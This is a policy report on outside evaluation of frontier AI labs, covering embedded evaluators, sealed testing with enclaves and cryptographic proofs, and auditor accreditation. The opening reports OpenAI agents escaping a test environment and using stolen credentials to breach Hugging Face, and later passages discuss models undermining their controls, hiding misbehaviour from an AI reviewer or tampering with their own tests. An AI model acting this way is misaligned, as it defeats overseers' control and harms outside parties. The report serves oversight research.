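In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident. The researchers had two days on site at first, and six in total after return visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).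 METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators more access, which he called "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar commitment. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

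Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the three researchers warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

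OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It declined to discuss the alleged violations in detail because it generally keeps employment matters private. The company said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

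The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Journal's sources, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

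The two accounts don't contradict each other completely. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have shared something company policy prohibited. He could also have followed the policy and lost his job for being inconvenient. Neither side has published evidence that would show which happened.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right than on whether they know which conversations were unacceptable. If they don't know, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce their fear of saying too much, without discussing the three cases, by publishing general rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator.

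### The contracts that followed

On 16 November OpenAI announced assessments by Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI said they would also support its commitments under a recent White House accord.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it. They will see selected models, including intermediate versions from training, along with code, training data and some training records. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, a limit emphasised by Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. But OpenAI also agreed not to hide data simply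 because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

The rules for Apollo's interviews are stricter than the letter's signatories wanted. Its team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. After the October dismissals, an employee with a serious concern might well decide not to approach them. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

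Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can also let OpenAI keep an accurate, embarrassing statement out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo may disclose such a refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions.

METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The second will test the company's monitoring, but its scope was still under discussion when OpenAI announced the programme.

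Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is closer to supplementation than to an independent check.

| What the letter's signatories want | What the announced terms provide |
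|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Several organisations | Four, with different tasks |
| Redactions only for listed reasons | OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information; it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Direct contact with the board | Transluce can take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee |
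| Protection from retaliation | Transluce lists no promise about lawsuits or future funding |
| Access like that of senior staff | Selected models, records and employees; no internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx |

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right, judging by the published terms. OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. The terms of that assessment will be a better test of whether OpenAI follows through.

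### Researchers nobody invited

Embedded evaluators work inside a company on terms it has accepted. Other researchers test public models without asking permission, and a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue them. At a workshop held by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence argued that independent evaluators can examine systems more broadly and deeply than companies that "write their own tests" and grade themselves.

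*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for outside researchers who test AI models. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting their findings. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need this second protection because they send the same requests as attackers when they test safeguards, and an automated filter can't easily tell the two groups apart.

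An attacker could exploit this by claiming to be a researcher. The proposal allows companies to let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers qualify. That would also stop a company from protecting only researchers it favors, but it could exclude skilled people without an institution. A reasonable compromise would be to offer protection from lawsuits to anyone who follows the reporting rules, and to require vetting only for people who want to keep sending dangerous requests from the same account.

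A company that offers a safe harbour can waive only its own right to sue, so its promise wouldn't protect a researcher whose test damaged someone else's computer or broke a criminal law. A safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers more access than customers already have. It would help them show that a safeguard fails, but they still couldn't check the company's training records or rule out a hidden ability.

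### Whether access produces evidence

By September 2026, several AI companies had promised to give outside evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make the results useful. A team can spend months inside a company and produce little useful evidence if it looks in the wrong place, runs out of time or can't publish what it finds.

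In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators had so much material and so few days that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Even so, delegating the reading to an AI reviewer may have been the right choice. Suppose 5 of 10,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour. People who read 500 at random have about a 23% chance of seeing any of the five. An AI reviewer that reads them all and has an independent 60% chance of catching each bad one will find at least one 99% of the time. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts, people will have about 100 false alarms to check by hand, which is manageable. But if the five agents hid their misbehaviour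 in the same way, the reviewer's chances of catching each one would not be independent, and it might miss them all.

Access can produce strong evidence when evaluators know what they are looking for. METR recently helped OpenAI stress-test its monitoring, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes. If evaluators in an exercise like this found that nobody was monitoring one kind of training run, they would reveal a gap that customers could never find by querying the public model.

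Evaluators need more evidence to report that a system has no serious weaknesses than to report that it has one, because they have to examine every part of the system to rule out gaps. If Transluce finds no serious weakness in OpenAI's tests, readers should look first at the list of requests that OpenAI declined.

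## Testing a secret model with secret questions

Evaluators who work inside a company see its private material, but they may have to reveal their own. When an evaluator sends a test question to a company's server, the company receives it in readable form and could later train on it, deliberately or by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had leaked about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to closed models in this way.

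The evaluator could keep her questions private by running the model herself, but then the company would have to hand over the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. Contracts and promises not to log questions reduce the risk, but each side still has to trust the other. Cryptography and specialised hardware can replace some of that trust.

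### Hashes, enclaves and attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that matches it. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash of her questions today and the questions themselves next year. Anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that she hasn't changed them. Cryptographers call this a commitment, and Rajore and colleagues compare it to a locked box whose contents can't change after the owner hands it over.

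A plain hash hides a file only if outsiders can't guess what is in it. Suppose an evaluator commits to the score at which she would call a model dangerous, a whole number from 0 to 100. A company could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. She can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before she hashes it. She later reveals the string along with the score.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The chip also creates a temporary encryption key whenever an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

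Remote attestation lets a user check which software the enclave is running. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs a report that lists the hashes. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones she expects. She also sends a fresh random number that the report must include, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. Ideally, the software's developers publish source code that anyone can compile into an identical program, so she knows which code each hash represents. She sends confidential data only after every hash matches.

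### A sealed test, step by step

These steps combine the procedure of Trask and colleagues with commitments like those that Rajore and colleagues propose for test questions:

1. The evaluator hashes her questions and scoring code, the company hashes its weights, and they exchange or publish the hashes.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That side can switch it off but can't look inside.
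3. Each side asks for an attestation report and checks it.
4. Each side reads the other's code. Either may black out sensitive parts, provided the enclave's software restricts those parts to an approved list of functions that can't send data out.
5. Both sides send their files over encrypted connections, and the enclave confirms that the files match the published hashes.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the code, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.
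7. When the evaluator eventually releases her questions, anyone can check them against the first hash. The company never has to release its weights, but an auditor can use their hash to check whether another copy is the same.

The two sides have to decide carefully which results each of them receives. Full transcripts include the questions, so only the evaluator should receive them. The evaluator must approve every run, so she knows how many versions of the model the company has tried on her questions. The public had no such count for Chatbot Arena until outside researchers estimated one.

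### The Gemini pilot

In *Double Blind Evals*, published in November 2026, Trask and colleagues describe what they believe is the first test of this kind to protect both one organisation's proprietary model and another's closed benchmark. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and came from a reserve of AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit evaluator, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

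The enclave ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypted its memory and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the uploads and approvals. In a smaller 2024 trial that involved no real secrets, OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute had tested the method by running GPT-2, a long-public model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. They take this figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and don't report measuring it in the pilot. Rajore and colleagues measured the overhead on similar hardware in 2024. Their enclave slowed Meta's Llama 2 7B by about 1% and a much smaller model, BERT-Base, by about 18%, so the low figure is plausible for large models on one chip. Larger models need many connected chips, which the pilot didn't test. Legal agreements and code review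 took more effort than the computing.

An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation report. Much of AVERI's protection against Google therefore depended on systems that Google controlled. Evaluators could reduce this problem by using a cloud that neither they nor the developer owns and checking the chip's signature themselves.

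The pilot also departed from its design in two ways. First, Gemini uses proprietary components that the team couldn't easily replace with open ones, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to approved functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Second, outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because Google's private signing keys go into each build. AVERI couldn't verify everything for itself, but its questions were much better protected than if it had sent them to an ordinary server.

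Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could one day catch a model that tampers with its own test, because the hashes would no longer match. But the machine hashes software when it loads, so a model that altered a program already in memory might go undetected unless the enclave kept checking.

### Replacing trust in hardware with cryptography

TRUCE, the earlier version of this idea from Microsoft Research India, supports five arrangements. In three, everyone trusts the model's owner, the owner of the questions or a third party to run the test honestly. The fourth uses an enclave. The fifth uses secure multi-party computation, in which two computers exchange random-looking messages to calculate the result together without either seeing the other's data.

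This last method doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer, but it is slow and uses a lot of bandwidth. Rajore and colleagues needed 12.3 seconds per question for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.05 seconds in an enclave. At that rate, a test of 5,153 questions would take almost 18 hours instead of under five minutes, and the two computers would exchange about 199 terabytes. Both sides must also know the model's architecture, and the most efficient versions of the method assume that both sides follow the protocol.

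### Zero-knowledge proofs and what they cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced a particular answer. The company expresses the model's calculations as equations between polynomials, and the verifier checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and the verifier chooses from 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false equation has less than one chance in 10³¹ of passing.

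Until recently such proofs were impractical for large models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster system for the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its costs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), from the same month, presents a system that handles longer texts but doesn't hide the weights, so it suits auditors of open-weight models.

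| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What one proof checks | One generated token by default; a whole reply by a looser rule | A whole reply |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the chip time | 41 to 50 times as long |
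| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. But they suggest that an evaluator could afford proofs for a modest test. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so a thousand such requests would cost $64 and take about 26 hours on one chip. Tests of agents are much harder to prove because they can use far more tokens. In the International Network's July 2025 exercise, a single attempt at a hacking task could use 2.5 million.

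Proving time can grow more slowly than model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system for zero-knowledge proofs about a model's training. For 512 tokens, the system took 16 seconds to prove the calculations it covers for a model with 0.125 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model about 100 times larger, with 13 billion.

Spot checks can be much faster than full proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a record of the calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then opens a small part of it for checking. An earlier full proof system took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. However, the spot check reveals some of the model's weights, which a company with a closed model might not accept.

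These systems can hide the model but not the questions, because the company has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof. A zero-knowledge proof can stop a company from inventing a score on a public test, but an evaluator who wants to keep the questions private still needs an enclave or multi-party computation.

Full proofs also usually concern a copy of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas companies normally serve models that use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds slightly differently. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof about the copy is not a proof about the model customers use. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on 86.3% of next-token predictions in a set of Wikipedia articles. On two standard benchmarks, the copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so the conversion may have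 little effect on average scores even when it changes individual answers. It may have a larger effect on the result of a safety test that depends on a few rare answers.

Song's own system leaves the served model unchanged and checks random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding. If a fraction *σ* of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* samples all miss it is (1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*. With half the work wrong and 105 samples, the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, low enough to deter a provider that keeps retrying. But the default setting reliably catches only providers that get at least half the work wrong, or that break the sampling rules for at least half the tokens. A cheater could stay just below both limits on every reply. Lowering both limits to a tenth requires 691 samples instead of 105 and about 6.6 times the proving work. Even limits of a tenth would be too loose for an evaluation in which changing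 one word can turn a refusal into compliance.

### The LLM Olympiad

Enclaves and proofs protect secrets during a test. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an event that needs secrecy only until the event ends. As in a school mathematics olympiad, entrants know the rules in advance but not the problems.

The organisers would put out an open call to researchers for difficult tasks, and anyone who contributed one normally couldn't enter a model. A small committee would choose the tasks, encrypt them and publish a hash of the archive. Entrants would submit a final version of their model before seeing any task, without knowing what kinds to expect, such as reasoning or translation. The organisers would run every entry through the same test harness with the same limits on time and length. If they found a scoring bug during the event, they would announce it, fix it and rerun every entry.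 After the event, they would release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

Cruz and Aji argue that each safeguard fails without the others. If the tasks are secret but entrants run their own tests, they can choose settings that raise their scores. If everyone uses the same harness but the tasks are already public, models may have trained on them. If entrants don't have to commit to one version, they can try many and publish the best result. With that commitment, a team could still try many versions before the event, but it would have to choose one without seeing the tasks.

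Experimental evidence supports using fresh questions. When researchers wrote new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark, some models in the Phi and Mistral families did up to 13% worse on them than on the original.

Releasing the tasks afterwards also makes leaks during the event less damaging. A company gains little from seeing a question that the organisers will publish next week, provided its entry is frozen. This is hard to verify for closed models, because companies would answer through their own servers and could secretly send hard questions to a stronger model. Cruz and Aji would therefore report closed models separately, as results with lower assurance. Running these models in enclaves could raise that assurance, though the proposal doesn't include this.

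Nobody has yet run the event as proposed. Each event would need good new tasks, and a small set might favour whichever skills the committee chose. Cruz and Aji suggest one event a year alongside ordinary benchmarks, which seems a sensible scale for a first attempt.

### What a correct sealed test can't show

A perfectly sealed test shows only that the agreed code ran on the committed files and produced the reported result. The questions may still be bad, so Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor check a random sample. If only 95% of the questions are sound, the chance that 100 randomly chosen questions all pass is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The question-setter would have to commit to the full set first. Otherwise, she could show the auditor good questions and use worse ones in the test. But the audit examines questions one at a time, so it can't show whether the test as a whole measures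 the right ability.

The company may also deploy a different model from the one it submitted. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verification, singles out proof of which version is running as useful and feasible with current methods. A company could serve its model from an enclave and attest to the hash of the weights, so customers could compare it with the hash from the evaluation. Anthropic has described related tools that make data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy.

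A model with the same weights could still behave differently, because the company could change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the time the model spends reasoning. An attestation would have to cover those too. Even then, any change produces a new hash, so an outsider who sees that the hashes differ can't tell whether the company fixed a typo in the instructions or removed a safeguard.

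Sealing the questions doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on similar material. A company that knows a test covers password theft could train its model on thousands of password-theft puzzles without ever seeing the real questions. Copies of the questions may also exist online. Cruz and Aji therefore describe a good Olympiad result as stronger evidence of general ability than a public leaderboard gives, but not as proof that the model had never seen the material. An auditor could search the training data for copies, perhaps inside another enclave.

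### Who holds the questions

A private test hides its questions from critics as well as developers. Wohnig and colleagues object that private benchmarks transfer authority to whoever runs them, because that organisation alone controls who takes the test, what it contains and how it is scored. This matters even if the organisation is honest. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K, but after researchers corrected its faulty questions, Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers could make these corrections because GSM8K was public. If the questions had been private, outsiders would have kept believing the two models were equally good at them.

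To answer their own objection, Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, and they have built a prototype. Contributors commit to their questions before any model receives them, and at least three reviewers check parts of each test. New tests continually replace old ones. Once a test is retired, the platform publishes its questions, the models' answers and the reviews, so anyone can compare the questions with the original commitment and look for mistakes or bias. Wohnig and colleagues also propose that several institutions share control of an exam board and rotate its members.

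Releasing the questions later allows much of the criticism that secrecy prevents. Commitments make the release more useful because the organisers can't quietly fix a bad question beforehand. But commitments prevent selective reporting only if the organisers must reveal every question set they committed to. Otherwise, they could commit to ten sets, run them all and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. They could avoid suspicion by numbering the sets publicly and accounting for each.

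Criticism after a test's questions are released may also come too late to affect a decision. If a test stays private for a year and a company uses it to justify releasing a model in the first month, critics can't show that the test was faulty until people have used the model for 11 months. That delay is tolerable for a public ranking of mathematical ability, but before a decision about a dangerous model, independent reviewers should read the questions and publish their objections in general terms.

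Some questions, including detailed ones about making biological weapons, should never become public. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying release or redacting parts of security-sensitive tasks, but a critic can't properly assess a question whose essential details are missing. Authority over these tests therefore stays with the few people allowed to read the questions.

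## How evaluators could be accredited and paid

Outsiders who can't see a private test have to rely on the people who can. Accreditation, an authority's formal recognition that an evaluator or auditor is competent and independent, could give outsiders a reason to trust them. But an accredited auditor may still go easy on a company that pays it, so the source of payment also matters.

### The chain of assurance

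Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop customers from using a model for cyberattacks. An auditor checks the claim, an accreditor checks the auditor, and a government recognises the accreditor. In the UK the accreditor is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which the government appointed. A customer who knows nothing about the auditor can rely on the accreditor's judgement.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguishes accreditation, which applies to organisations, from certification, which applies to individual professionals. It reserves "third-party" for auditors that have no contract with the company they audit, so an auditor that the developer hires is a second party.

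An accreditor can judge an auditor's competence by examining its staff, its independence by reading its accounts and contracts, and its procedures by reviewing its files from past audits. These checks don't show that the auditor's conclusions are right, so the accreditor also needs test cases whose answers it already knows.

An accreditor can test a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water by giving it a sample with a known amount of lead added. Nobody knows the true danger of a frontier model, so an accreditor can't check a verdict of "safe" in the same way. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that there is little agreement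 about which risks matter most.

An accreditor could train hidden flaws into models and test whether evaluators find them. Suppose it prepares ten models with one flaw each and requires evaluators to find at least seven flaws. If the results are independent, an evaluator who finds 80% of such flaws will pass 88% of the time, and one who finds half will pass 17% of the time. The test would screen out many weak evaluators, although planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

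Unsettled methods also make it hard to hold auditors liable for mistakes. One commenter quoted in NTIA's *Independent evaluations*, part of a US government report, thought audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors might be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. An auditor can answer yes or no to whether a company ran the tests it promised, but has to use judgement to decide whether those tests were good enough. A court would struggle to call a reasonable judgement negligent when the field has no agreed standard.

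### How far existing standards fit AI

ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, already publish general standards for bodies that test, inspect and certify. Accreditors in many industries use these standards, which fit some kinds of AI evaluation better than others.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Fit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Good, because it covers how an accreditor works in any field |
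| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Partial: evaluators could follow its rules on records and uncertainty, but it also requires them to validate methods they invent |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Partial: it allows for professional judgement, which suits a review of a company's safeguards |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Poor for now: certifiers need agreed requirements, and models change often |
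| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Bodies that certify management systems | Good for checking how a company manages AI, but not for what its models can do |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify people | Reasonable, once the field agrees on what evaluators should know |

Accreditation best fits audits of management systems, which check whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records. A developer can therefore get a genuine certificate for its management before anyone can offer a comparable one for its models. Customers might take the certificate as evidence that the models are safe, another example of what Lee calls inference by false ascent.

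### Who counts as qualified

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI audits, evaluations, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that professionals need technical and legal knowledge and experience in managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each they need and who should accredit or certify them. Some thought standards would make audits clearer and more consistent, while others had found that standards narrowed what an audit covered. The researchers conclude that accreditation won't solve every problem. They recommend certifying people in separate tracks, because auditing AI in finance takes different knowledge from auditing it in social media.

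Evaluators may need a very wide range of skills. The Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines for policymakers mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Under the guidelines, auditors should also examine incentives inside the company. Few small organisations can do all this, so an accreditor would do better to approve each organisation for particular kinds of work. Lead auditors could then hire specialists for work they aren't approved to do.

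Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argued in November 2026 that the recent White House accord leaves a large gap because it calls for independent assessors without defining who qualifies. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, then agrees to a narrow audit of them and reports that they work. A customer might mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties before work starts, and have their work independently reviewed.

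Desai's argument is sound, even though her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if companies had to hire accredited assessors. She also concedes that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, while firms like hers know more about governance and internal controls, and that neither background qualifies anyone to assess everything. Accreditors risk basing their rules on the paperwork that established audit firms already have. A small team that is very good at finding flaws in models might then fail to qualify while a large firm with little experience of models passes.

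### Four levels of assurance

Even a well-qualified auditor can't learn much in a week. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a company's safety and security, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level requires more access and time than the one below.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Duration | What the audit can establish | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
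|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning and word probabilities; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Some honest mistakes about that system | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Months at least | More about company practices, with less reliance on the company's word | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
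| AAL-3, high | The internals of all models, and any other area of concern | Several years | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | All systems, computing hardware and governance | Continuous | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. AAL-1 access is broader than its "black-box" label suggests because it includes word probabilities.

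The assessments that OpenAI announced in November don't fit neatly into one level. Apollo Research's project resembles AAL-2 in its length and access, but it covers a single subject, while an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's wider practices. Transluce's six-week project is closer to AAL-1.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of its developer. A company might protect its public product well while staff use a riskier experimental model with broader permissions. It might also have strict login checks for customers but weak security on the servers that hold its model weights. A thief who took the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

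The levels measure what goes into an audit, such as months of work and types of access. Nobody has measured how often an AAL-2 audit finds a serious problem that an AAL-1 audit would miss. It could help to have teams with different levels of access search for the same planted flaws. Until someone does this, "moderate assurance" is an informed judgement about how much confidence an audit deserves.

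Customers may also read too much into a label. In finance, many people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues warn of this "expectations gap", which could easily appear in AI too. A company could advertise that it was "independently audited" without mentioning that AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive its auditors.

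### Who would oversee the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets and can fine them or bar them from this work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve its standards. The AI version would also need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but it would work at the speed of the private sector.

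They prefer private auditors under public supervision because most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. They also argue that dividing the work prevents any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. Many of them have an interest in this conclusion because they work for evaluators or other organisations that could gain from a market in AI audits. But finance already divides the work between private auditors and public supervisors.

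The PCAOB comparison is weaker on technical standards. Its inspectors can check an auditor's files against detailed accounting and auditing rules that took decades to develop. An AI overseer would have few such rules at first. It could begin by checking easier things, such as whether auditors disclosed conflicts of interest, kept logs and reported what access the company refused.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a different model, also taken from financial regulation. In a July 2026 essay, he called for a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body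 would check developers directly, instead of checking their auditors as a PCAOB-style body would. A single tester would be simpler, and developers couldn't choose a lenient auditor. But they would have a strong reason to seek influence over the tester, and if it overlooked a danger, there might be no second opinion.

Under a third model, a government would license several independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the policy nonprofit Fathom introduced this framework in June 2025 and helped draft language for a congressional bill that includes it. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for IVOs and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, says that without government oversight,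 evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

A licence reduces this danger only if the government is willing and able to revoke it. If companies can choose among ten licensed organisations, the most lenient one may attract the most clients, and officials would have to notice its leniency from its reports. Officials could repeat a random sample of each organisation's tests, but that would require much of the expertise that private testers were licensed to provide.

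Licensing evaluators also doesn't settle what they should examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An accredited auditor can carry out a narrow audit perfectly and still leave job applicants no better protected. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who helped write the paper, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because a law requires it.

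### What happens when the client pays

A company can influence an evaluation's result by choosing the evaluator, paying it and being free to hire another one next year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Evaluators may therefore soften a report even if the company doesn't ask them to.

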